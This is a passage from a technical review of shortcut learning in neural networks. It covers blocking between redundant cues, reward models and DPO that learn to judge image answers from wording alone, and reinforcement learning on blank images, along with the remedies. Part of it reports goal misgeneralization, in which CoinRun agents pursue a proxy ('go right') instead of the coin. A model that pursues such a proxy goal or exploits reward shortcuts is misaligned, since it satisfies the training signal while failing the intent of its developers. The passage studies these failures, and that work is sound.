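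A strong channel can still be blocked if the model learns the weak one first. If the weak channel's contribution reaches 1, it leaves no error, and the strong channel gains nothing. If the weak channel has reached only 0.8, the remaining 0.2 is split 9 to 1 in the strong channel's favor, so the strong channel ends with 0.18. If a developer hides the already-predictive channel in some training examples, the error returns in those examples.

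### When the shortcut is sometimes wrong

A shortcut that sometimes fails leaves some error for the other channel to reduce. Suppose channel A still has strength 3 but now indicates the right answer 90% of the time, while channel B is always right. Only one setting of the weights now minimises the squared error, and it ignores A completely. Gradient descent reaches that setting slowly. With the same step size, and averaging over all the examples, A contributes 0.65 and B contributes 0.22 after 10 steps. For about the first 30 steps, the model is wrong on every example where the two channels disagree. After 100 steps, A contributes 0.14 and B contributes 0.83.

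This also explains an apparent conflict with *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, which found that linear models have almost no availability bias, and proved that they have none under simplifying assumptions. The two features in that paper have separate noise, so one linear combination of them is best, and a linear model trained for long enough will approach it. Fully redundant channels have no single best combination, so which one the model learns depends on their relative strength. If one channel is slightly unreliable, relative strength affects how long the model takes to correct itself, and training may stop before it does.

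Errors in the easy cue had the same effect on Wolnitza and Dellen's networks. When the dots were misleading in 23% of training images, networks with 100 hidden units scored 85% on symbols alone, up from 33%.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes the difference in speed more generally. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the model's output on another. Its *eigenfunctions* are patterns in the output that training corrects independently, each at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Of the two patterns in the example above, the one made up mostly of the shortcut has an eigenvalue of 9.7 and the other has an eigenvalue of 0.34, so training corrects the first about 29 times as fast.

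Lim and colleagues proved that, in linear networks, when most training examples cluster around a shortcut, the patterns tied to those clusters have the larger eigenvalues. A feature can therefore be highly available because it is common, as well as because it is strong.

They also found that the imbalance can outlast training. For clusters that lie in unrelated directions, the final weight on cluster $k$ has size

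$$|w_k|=\frac{\pi_k m_k}{\sigma^2+\pi_k m_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is its distance from the origin, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%, both at distance 1. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If it is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. When examples vary a lot within each cluster, the rare cases that contradict the shortcut thus have little influence even on a fully trained model. The proofs cover linear networks only, but small nonlinear networks behaved similarly. On the bird photographs, the features with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the background.

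Timing also matters. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid textures over small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object's label. They trained two image networks this way, then fine-tuned them on images whose textures predicted the label very well. They then tested the networks on images in which the object and the texture indicated different labels.

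| Early images with a matching texture | Conflicts answered by object, before fine-tuning | After one pass of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Starting with an unreliable texture did steer the networks towards the objects, but a single pass through texture-rich data nearly erased the benefit. Although the networks were trained on the object cue first, they had learned it too poorly for it to block the texture. Their accuracy was 30.5%, which left most of the error for the texture to reduce. More of the benefit survived on simpler images of handwritten digits. After one pass of fine-tuning, a small network whose early textures had matched the digit 25% of the time still named the digit in 63% of conflicts, compared with 3% for one whose textures had always matched.

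Park and colleagues also blurred or otherwise degraded the images while leaving the texture perfectly predictive. The networks still followed the texture, so degrading the images was less effective at discouraging the shortcut than making the texture less reliable.

### What depth adds

In a deep network, the effect of strength depends on where the channels meet. Suppose each channel in the linear example passes through two weights in a row before the model adds the results. A channel's output depends on the product of its weights, and each weight's update is proportional to the other weight, so a channel learns faster as its weights grow. With strengths of 3 and 1 and all four weights starting at 0.01, channel A ends with about 99.85% of the answer and channel B with 0.15%. With weights that start at 0.1, the split is roughly 97% to 3%.

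If the channels are instead combined in the first layer and share the second weight, that weight scales both updates equally, so the split stays close to 90–10 when the starting weights are near zero.

*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a review of the solutions training tends to find, draws the same contrast for classifiers. Linear networks that feed every input to every first-layer unit (fully connected networks) tend towards the same solution as a single-layer model, whereas those that keep each input on its own path tend towards sparse solutions, which use few inputs.

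When the channels aren't perfectly redundant, a deep linear network usually learns to use both, but only after a *unimodal phase* in which it uses just one. The deeper the layer that combines the channels, the longer this phase lasts. If the network has more weights than the data can determine, it can rely on one channel permanently. Some nonlinear networks behave the same way.

*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) examines the layers after the point where the inputs are combined. It attributes the loss of one kind of input partly to single units that entangle features from several inputs, and partly to networks' tendency towards simple solutions. Training the neglected part of the network to imitate the dominant part reduced the problem.

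### Reward from a group of answers

All the models so far learn from the correct label of every example. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from answers it has produced, and GRPO adds a further condition. As in the worked chart example, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives no information about correctness. If each of $G$ answers is independently right with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

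$$P(\text{mixed})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of five contains both correct and incorrect answers is 0.94 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.14 when $p$ is 0.97. When a shortcut succeeds 97% of the time, about six groups in seven therefore provide no training signal about correctness. A separate reward for format may still distinguish the answers, however, and the model can keep changing after its reward levels off. At $p=0.97$, the chance rises to 0.39 with groups of sixteen, the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

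The formula is symmetrical, so a group of five answers with a 3% success rate is also mixed only 14% of the time. A model that reads charts badly may therefore produce few mixed groups on either kind of question, because nearly all its attempts are right when the wording gives the answer away and nearly all may be wrong when only the chart would help.

The effect resembles blocking, since the channel that already earns the reward removes the signal another could learn from, but the signal disappears differently. In the linear model, the updates shrink smoothly with the error. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the spread of the group's rewards, so one wrong answer among five still has an advantage of −2 and the four right ones +0.5 each. Groups with both right and wrong answers become rare, but each still produces a large update.

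GRPO also depends on sampling. The linear model adjusts both weights at every step, but GRPO can favour chart reading over guessing only if some of the answers in the group came from reading the chart. If 1% of answers come from reading the chart, only about 5% of five-answer groups contain at least one.

### The coin at the end of the level

Earlier experiments with game-playing agents showed that reward can fail to determine which of two cues a reinforcement learning agent follows. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the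 agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this combination of intact skill and the wrong goal *goal misgeneralization*.

The coin still had some influence, since even these agents missed it less often than an agent would have if it had been invisible. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents go for it far more often. A similar remedy was less effective in a maze game where the cheese always lay in the top right corner. When the cheese's position was varied within a region around the corner, the agents continued to use location as a guide until that region was quite large.

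Their training algorithm has two parts, an *actor* that picks the moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. Both learned from the same reward in the same levels, but they learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level and barely changed when the coin was missing. The actor moved right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

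In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When then offered a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. This resembles the preference for colour over shape that Scimeca and colleagues found. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, a larger follow-up with more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze, suggests a less general explanation. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel (screens build colours from red, green and blue). The choice of channel was arbitrary, and repeating the same training with a different random seed could change the preference.

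Scimeca and colleagues found the same order from ten random starts, so the two results differ in how much they depend on the random start. A plausible reason is the gap between the cues. In their pictures, colour needed about a quarter as many weights as size, and a gap that large can outweigh the effect of a random start. When two cues are almost equally available, small initial differences may decide which one is learned.

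### Where training starts

These calculations and experiments leave out much of what happens in a large language model. The networks are small, and none answers questions in words. The linear model gives each channel a fixed weight, whereas a language model can use the chart for one question and the wording for the next. The linear model also treats each channel's strength as fixed, but a language model gets better at reading charts as it trains on them.

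Even the 90–10 split depends on plain gradient descent. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates by their typical size. With Adam, both weights in the two-weight example would grow at the same rate, so strengths of 3 and 1 would give a 75–25 split.

The linear model's largest omission is pretraining. It starts from zero, but a language model has already learned from text when reward training begins. The language model may be able to guess "December" from the wording before it has earned any reward. If so, the wording starts with a large contribution, and the chart can gain only from the errors that remain. In the blocking example, a head start of 0.8 for one channel left the other, though three times as strong, with 18% of the answer.

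Pretraining can instead make the intended channel easier to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* cites an earlier finding that, when two features are equally predictive, networks usually rely on the one that a linear classifier can read more easily from the network before training. In the paper's own tests on the bird photographs, an image network pretrained on a large set of labelled pictures was still sensitive to how prominent the background was, but the researchers concluded that pretraining had helped. Likewise, an image encoder that already makes bar heights easy to read would make the chart easier to use from the start of reward training. To predict which channel a model will learn to use, a developer therefore needs to measure how well the model can answer from each one before reward training begins.

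## Do preference labels teach models to judge answers without the image?

When two answers describe a picture, the label marking one as better should depend on the picture, but the wording of the answers often predicts the label almost as well. A reward model can then learn to reproduce the labels from the wording alone, and DPO can train a model that writes answers to rely on wording in the same way. Researchers have found both problems in open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, along with partial remedies.

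### Reward models that lose little without images

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three public datasets of preference pairs about images. In VLFeedback, the largest, GPT-4V judged the answers. In POVID, the worse answers were correct answers with errors inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in a model's answers. Each reward model started from InternVL2-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. The image encoder stayed frozen, so training could change how the model used visual features but not the features themselves.

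The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the better answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset each had trained on, but 68.1% on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID did slightly worse than guessing on RLHF-V. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback from 79,000 training questions to 3,000, accuracy on the other datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

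On familiar data, removing the images from both training and testing lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points. Removing them only from training lowered it by 1.4 points, and removing them only from testing lowered it by 2.8. On POVID, a reward model that never received an image was still right 99.5% of the time.

As with any removal test, small drops don't show that a model ignores images when it has them, so Li and colleagues also looked at cases where the text misleads. They trained a text-only reward model on the same data and used it to divide each unfamiliar test set into pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly. *Shortcut-failure degradation* (SFD) is the difference in the ordinary reward model's accuracy between these groups:

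$$\text{SFD}=\text{Acc}(\text{pairs the text-only model ranks correctly})-\text{Acc}(\text{pairs it ranks wrongly})$$

SFD averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5, so the ordinary models, which had the images, tended to fail where the text-only models failed. Some of this gap would appear even if a model used images well, because any two models are likely to fail on the pairs that are hard or mislabelled. SFD therefore probably overstates reliance on text.

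Answer length is one cue in the text. The better answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs but only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a preference for long answers learned from RLHF-V would mislead a model on POVID. But the text-only models lost little accuracy when Li and colleagues balanced the answer lengths in the test sets.

A subtler cue in POVID is that the inserted errors often add descriptive detail the question didn't ask for. Suppose the question is whether a man is holding an umbrella, and the worse answer adds that a dog is sitting beside him. A reward model can learn that unrequested detail marks the worse answer, without checking the image for a dog. In one such case, Li and colleagues made small changes to both answers, after which neither the ordinary nor the text-only reward model scored the right one higher.

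The amount of image detail available to the models also seems to matter. When they could split each picture into more pieces and so receive finer detail, accuracy on unfamiliar data generally rose. But SFD barely fell between 6 and 12 pieces, so finer detail alone didn't solve the problem.

### More weight for pairs that text cannot decide

Li and colleagues' remedy uses a text-only reward model to find the pairs that need the image:

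1. Start two identical reward models. Train the main one on the pairs with their images and the other on the same pairs without them.
2. For each pair, compute both losses, $L_{\text{image}}$ for the main model and $L_{\text{text}}$ for the text-only one, and from them a weight:

$$w=\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}}}$$

3. Multiply the main model's loss on that pair by $w$, treating $w$ as a fixed number so that the model can't reduce its loss by changing the weight.
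4. After training, discard the text-only model.

Some invented probabilities show the effect.

| Text-only model's probability for the better answer | Main model's probability for it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.88 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

A pair gets little weight if the text alone is enough to identify the preferred answer, even if the main model is still unsure about it. Pairs get the most weight when the text is misleading and the image has begun to help.

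With this change, average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The small loss is consistent with the model having given up some cues that work only within one dataset. Models with 2 and 4 billion weights gained less on unfamiliar datasets, improving by 6.4 and 6.8 points.

The reweighted models were also better at choosing among answers. Li and colleagues generated 64 answers to each question with InternVL2-8B, then used a reward model to pick one and GPT-4o to grade the picks. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of mixed visual skills, answers without selection scored 43.4. Answers picked by the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V scored 39.9, although that model was 87% accurate on its own dataset. Answers picked by the reweighted version scored 44.5. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) likewise reports that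 higher accuracy on preference benchmarks does not necessarily mean better selection of a model's outputs.

The method's theoretical justification assumes that each loss has settled at the uncertainty that remains given its inputs. The weight is then approximately

$$w\approx\frac{1}{2-\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{I(V;Y\mid T)}{H(Y\mid T)}$$

where $Y$ is the label, $T$ the text and $V$ the image, and $\rho$ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes. The weight runs from 0.5 when the image adds nothing to 1 when it settles the matter. In practice, the method applies weights from the start of training, before the losses have settled, and to single pairs, whereas $\rho$ describes an average over many.

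It also assumes that the image can predict any label the text can't. This fails for mislabelled pairs, where neither the text nor the image predicts the wrong label, so the pair keeps more weight than one whose label the text predicts. Some text cues are also legitimate, since an answer that ignores the question is worse whatever the image shows. *MSRL* (2026) relies on this skill of judging answers from text transferring to images. It trains reward models on plentiful text-only preferences first and argues that more of this training improves their later judgments about images.

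### Scoring a response without its prompt

A text reward model also has two inputs, the prompt and the response, and could learn to score the response with little regard to the prompt, though there is less evidence on this than on images. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trained a decoder to recover the prompt from a response, then tested whether it could tell preferred responses from rejected ones. Its accuracy stayed near 50% however much data was used, probably because both responses in an ordinary pair address the prompt about equally well. If so, the labels do little to teach a reward model to check relevance, but the result doesn't measure how often reward models neglect it.

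*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a remedy by Liu and colleagues, who add training data designed to separate signals that depend on the prompt from artefacts that don't. A direct check would be to score the same two responses under a different prompt and see whether their ranking changes.

### Why DPO can leave the image out

DPO trains the answering model directly, but its loss has the same gap. Call the question $x$, the image $m$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the model's preference between the two answers into a part that exists without the image and a part that the image adds:

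$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,m)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}}_{\Delta_t}+\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,m)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x,m)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}}_{\Delta_m}$$

DPO measures how far this preference has grown beyond that of the frozen reference copy. Using $\Delta_t^{\text{ref}}$ and $\Delta_m^{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's two parts, the loss on one pair is

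$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\Delta_t-\Delta_t^{\text{ref}})+(\Delta_m-\Delta_m^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula and $\beta$ is DPO's constant. Only the sum matters. With $\beta=0.1$, growth of 20 in the sum lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.13, whether it comes from the text part, the image part or both.

As in the two-weight linear model, the loss pushes equally on both parts of the sum, and the part that is easier to change grows faster. The push weakens as the sum grows, falling to about a quarter of its initial strength when the sum reaches 20 and about 4% at 40. If the preferred answers share some feature of wording, the model can learn to favour that feature, so that the image adds little.

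*Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) points out the same gap for a caption supplied alongside the image, since the loss doesn't require the preference to depend on the caption. The way researchers build the pairs may add to the problem. *P²-DPO* (2026) argues that pairs made by correcting an answer's text give the weights that process images a weaker training signal than pairs whose answers differ in how much they depend on the image.

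In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, an open model with 3 billion weights, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with every image removed. They compared the two models on MMHalBench, which has 96 questions about images and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers from 0 to 6. The model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly higher. Wang and colleagues call this *unconditional preference*, meaning that the model learns which answer to prefer regardless of the image.

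The comparison has limited power. DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement to attribute to either channel, and 96 questions are too few to detect small differences.

### Same answer, different image

Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes. The preferred answer should be more likely with the original image $m_w$ than with a damaged copy $m_l$:

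$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,m_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,m_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m_l)}\right)$$

This closes the gap because a preference for certain wording contributes nothing to the loss. Each log-probability from the model in training is the sum of a text part, $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$, and whatever the image adds. The text part is the same for both images, so it cancels. The loss falls below its starting value of 0.69 only if replacing the other image with the original raises the answer's log-probability more in the model in training than in the reference model.

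DPO has another weakness that mDPO addresses. Because DPO compares answers only with each other, a model can lower its loss while making the preferred answer less likely, provided that the rejected answer falls further. mDPO adds an *anchor* term:

$$L_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,m_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x,m_w)}-\delta\right)$$

With the default $\delta=0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the anchor term is 0.69 if the preferred answer's log-probability hasn't changed, 1.31 if it has fallen by 10, and 0.31 if it has risen by 10. The full mDPO loss is the sum of the ordinary DPO loss, the image term and the anchor term.

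The next table shows what each term contributed for Bunny. The last column gives the share of picture descriptions on the Object HalBench benchmark that contained a *hallucination*, which here means a mention of something that isn't in the picture.

| | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO with the anchor term | 2.36 | 40.3% |
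| DPO with the image term | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all terms) | 2.96 | 27.0% |

Compared with DPO, mDPO improved scores most on questions with a false premise about the image, where the average rose from 1.50 to 4.17. This suggests that the model does some checking against the picture, although there were only about a dozen such questions. Part of the drop in hallucinations may come from caution, since on another benchmark, AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered 75.6% of the objects in the pictures before training and 67.4% after mDPO.

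The image term also departs from DPO's derivation, because the prompt-only term that cancels in ordinary DPO does not cancel when the two sides have different images. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, found that replacing the usual answer comparison with the image comparison lowered average benchmark scores by 0.56 to 1.97 points. Those runs also differed in what they compared, so the leftover term may not explain the whole drop. Their own method restores the cancellation by putting both images into one prompt, telling the model which one to answer about, and comparing two answers.

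### What the successors change

Three later methods share mDPO's aim but change different parts of the training:

- *Finer comparison of the text.* Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, keep the image comparison and add extra weight for the words that differ between the two answers, as well as a term computed token by token. On a 7-billion-weight model, LLaVA-1.6, the share of responses with hallucinated objects was 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Adding only the image comparison to DPO gave 9.8%, and adding only the finer text terms gave 9.2%. A fall in hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that a model has been trained to rely on the image.
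- *Different rejected answers.* Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, use no image comparison. They have the model write some answers with the image masked and others with the question masked, and train it to reject both kinds. A blind answer may happen to be right, as when the model guesses that a bear is brown, so their loss reduces the influence of doubtful pairs. *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses answers written without the image as rejected ones. In both methods, the two answers still share one image, so a model could learn to recognise the typical wording of a blind guess.
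- *Damage where it matters.* Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*, pick out keywords in the preferred answer, locate the matching regions of the picture and add noise mainly there. In a sample of 100 images, they had found only a 9% difference in performance between original and heavily degraded pictures after text-based preference training. They suggest that a model learns to spot simple damage within a few training steps, after which comparing images teaches it little more.

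### Reading the picture or noticing the damage

Jiang and colleagues' suggestion points to a possible shortcut in the image term. If every rejected picture contains noise or a missing area, a model can lower the loss by making specific answers less likely whenever it detects damage, without checking whether the picture supports the answer.

Experiments with different kinds of image damage don't settle whether this happens. In Fu and colleagues' tests, moderate noise worked best, with hallucinations in 4.9% of responses, compared with 9.4% for black images and 10.9% for unrelated ones. They argue that a model learns little from black or unrelated images because they are too easy to tell from the original. But in Feng and colleagues' tests of five kinds of damage, black images came second on MMHalBench, ahead of random crops, and third on AMBER, just behind random crops. The best results came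 from making 30 random masks, each covering 9% of the image, and keeping the one that changed the image's content most, as measured by a separate image model.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the model's internal representations were insensitive to images. They compared its representations of original pictures with those of pictures missing key content, and the two sets largely overlapped both before and after DPO. Training on masked pictures could separate them, but a model that had only learned to detect masks would show the same separation.

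Deng and colleagues avoided visible damage by using image-editing software to change one fact in a picture, such as an object's colour, and rewriting the answer to match. Their training includes both directions: the original answer should win for the original picture, and the rewritten answer for the edited one. A preference based only on text helps in one direction and hurts equally in the other. If $a$ is its contribution to the first comparison, the combined loss from text alone is

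$$-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-a)\ge 2\log 2$$

with equality only at $a=0$, so the model gains nothing from favouring either wording. This turns the counterfactual pair from a test into a training method. One shortcut could remain, if edited pictures and rewritten answers both carry traces of the software that made them.

The edited pairs were harder to learn than pairs whose second picture came from an image generator, which fits the idea that generated pictures differ in obvious ways such as style. But switching to edited pairs raised mDPO's average benchmark score only from 61.6 to 62.0 on one 7-billion-weight model and from 65.7 to 66.2 on another. Deng and colleagues' full method reached 63.4 and 66.8. On BLINK, a visual perception test, the first model scored 45.1 before training, 45.7 after mDPO with edited pairs and 49.4 after the full method. The second model scored 44.8, 48.0 and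 49.0 in the same three conditions, so mDPO with edited pairs achieved most of the full method's gain there.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of mDPO on VLind-Bench give more reason for doubt. The benchmark measures whether a model follows expectations learned from language when it should follow the picture. For a 13-billion-parameter model, mDPO cut the share of descriptions with hallucinated objects from 53.3% to 30.3%, but the language-prior score, where higher is better, fell from 20.9 to 16.9. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.4 with mDPO and 25.4 with DPO. However, it scored zero before either kind of training, so it may have been failing the test for some other reason. Counterfactual pairs of unedited photographs would be a cleaner test, because neither picture would contain damage to detect.

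## Does reinforcement learning on image questions teach a model to look?

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look if the model has to look to earn the reward. On ordinary geometry and physics questions, small open models gain much of their usual improvement even when every training picture is blank. When researchers built questions that require the picture, a model trained with the same kind of reward learned to find things it had previously missed, but it learned almost nothing from training on blank pictures. Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

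### Learning geometry from grey canvases

The 3-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on grey canvases made 52% of the gain on geometry problems that it made when trained with diagrams. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%. The larger model started at 23.5% on the geometry test and reached 48.3% after training with diagrams and 42.8% after training on grey canvases. They ran each kind of training only once at this size, and the 95% interval for the 78% figure is 64% to 92%.

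Learning to write answers in a form the grader could read may explain some of the blind runs' gain, but probably not all of it. The untrained smaller model gave no readable answer to 104 of the 601 test questions. On the other 497, grey training still produced 51% of the usual gain.

Better guessing from the wording doesn't explain much either, because it would raise the score with or without a diagram, and the smaller grey-trained model barely improved when tested without one. Better algebra could explain the improvement, since it helps only once the lengths and angles are known.

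To find out which visual skills had improved, Ye and colleagues tested the models on plots of labelled points, with three amounts of help:

- *Cued readout.* An arrow marks the point, and the model reads off its coordinate.
- *Find-and-bind.* The question names the point, and the model must locate it before reading the coordinate.
- *Discovery.* The question only describes the point, for example as the one with the smallest y-coordinate, so the model must also work out which point is meant.

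The first two tests used counterfactual pairs. After geometry training, the smaller model's score on cued readout rose by 14.3 points with real diagrams and 13.8 points with grey canvases. Its score on find-and-bind rose by 1.8 points with real diagrams, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and fell by 2.8 points with grey canvases. The larger model learned something about locating points from real diagrams. Its find-and-bind score rose by 3.5 points with real diagrams and by 1.2 points, within the margin of error, with grey canvases.

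### The same physics in words and in pictures

If training teaches a model to look, it should help most when the picture carries most of the information. *SEEPHYS PRO* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. Level 1 is text only. Level 2 moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. Level 3 moves the labels and values into the diagram too, and Level 4 puts the diagram and a handwritten statement of the problem into a single image.

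They then trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 8,000 other physics questions that GPT-5-mini had classified as needing their images. One run used the real images and the other used black ones. They evaluated both trained models on the test with real images.

| | Before training | Trained with real images | Trained with black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (all text) | 9.9% | 18.3% | 20.9% |
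| Level 4 (all image) | 6.4% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| Gap in points | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Gap as a share of Level 1 | 35% | 41% | 38% |

The gap in points more than doubled in both runs. Some of this increase is expected, because a model that loses a fixed share of its accuracy when text is replaced by an image loses more points as its accuracy rises. The last row corrects for this, and the corrected gap grew only a little. Training with real images clearly did not close the gap, but there is only weak evidence that it made the model relatively worse at using images.

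Xiang and colleagues next deleted part or all of the training text as well as the images. With a quarter of the text gone, blind training still raised accuracy on MathVerse by about 26.6 points at its best, but the gain was close to zero when all of the text was gone. On MMK12, a set of school mathematics questions, the gain fell from about 19.0 points to less than one. The gains on physics tests were noisier but also ended near zero.

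No single part of the text accounted for the gains. In mathematics, deleting the answer options reduced the gains. In physics, blind gains remained after most deletions of a single kind of content, such as formulas, numbers or background.

When Xiang and colleagues blacked out between 10% and 90% of the training images, the gains stayed positive and showed no steady trend, so they don't seem to come from something peculiar to all-black training. Learning the answer format doesn't fully explain the gains either. After the format reward had reached 90%, a 7-billion-parameter model gained another 21.2 points on MMK12 with real images and 19.1 with black ones. On MathVerse it gained 9.6 and 3.9 points, so real images helped considerably there.

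### A shortcut or better reasoning?

Leftover text can help a blind run by revealing answers through options and familiar templates, which would be a shortcut. It can also help by providing practice in physics, even when a missing diagram makes the problem impossible to solve properly. Deleting the text removes both kinds of help, so the deletion experiment can't separate their effects.

Xiang and colleagues attribute most of the gain on their own benchmark to better problem solving, such as choosing the right physical law and handling equations. The rise at Level 1 supports this, because the text there contains everything needed to solve the problem. A model that gets better at physics without using the picture has not learned a shortcut, if a shortcut means a rule that fails when conditions change.

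Larger models have shown similar gains when developers deliberately trained them without images. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral, describes reinforcement learning on text alone, starting from models that could already read images. Scores rose by 5%, to 70%, on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, and by 12%, to 52.1%, on a harder version that puts the question inside the picture. The largest improvements were on science questions that require reasoning in text.

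Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tried to estimate how many of a model's errors could be fixed by better perception and how many by better reasoning. For perception, they had a stronger model describe the picture without seeing the question, gave that description to the weaker model, and counted how many of its errors disappeared. For reasoning, they gave the weaker model's own description to the stronger model. Across four models and 17 benchmarks, reinforcement learning tended to help less where better descriptions would have fixed more errors, and more where better reasoning would have. These are correlations across benchmarks, but they agree with the blind-training results.

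A likely reason is that the reward depends more closely on reasoning than on seeing, as *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) argues. A model can read a diagram perfectly and earn no reward because it made a mistake in the algebra, so an outcome-only reward is a weak signal of whether the model read the diagram correctly. A higher benchmark score therefore can't show by itself whether vision or reasoning improved, as *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also argues.

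### When the ability to locate things declines

Longer training can improve a model's benchmark scores while damaging a visual skill it already had. Ye and colleagues call this *grounding corrosion*, where grounding means tying an answer to the right place in the picture. In two separate runs, they trained the 3-billion-parameter model for 400 steps with real geometry diagrams and tested it during training on geometry and on finding a named point.

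| Training steps | Geometry accuracy (run 1 / run 2) | Find-and-bind pairs solved (run 1 / run 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 43.1% / 42.8% | 47.7% / 46.5% |
| 200 | 48.3% / 49.6% | 45.0% / 44.7% |
| 400 | 43.6% / 45.3% | 40.7% / 41.3% |

Geometry accuracy peaked around step 200 and was still far above its starting level at the end of training, but by then both runs were worse than the untrained model at locating a named point. At the peak, the find-and-bind score had fallen by less than one point, so part of the decline came from training past the peak.

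A score can also stay steady while many individual answers change. Between steps 100 and 400 of the first run, 137 of the 601 geometry answers switched between right and wrong, for a net gain of three correct answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate a cause. Compared with the earlier 100-step runs, these runs lasted longer, updated the vision encoder (the part of the model that turns pictures into tokens) as well, used unfiltered questions and added a format reward. Bad training images can't be the whole explanation, because the three blind runs at this size damaged the same skill. Each failed 45 to 51 pairs that the untrained model had solved, including 39 that all three failed. Their wrong answers were almost always identical, most commonly 1 where the right answer was −1. Models trained with real diagrams often made the same mistakes.

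Other work gives a mixed picture of how common such losses are:

- *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model only on reasoning rewards lowered its perception performance by 7%.
- *Perception-R1* (2025) found no significant change in perception after training with an accuracy-only reward. But its test used only 50 problems, and in one comparison the two models differed on just six of them, five in one direction and one in the other. With so few differences, the result would have been significant only if all six had gone the same way.
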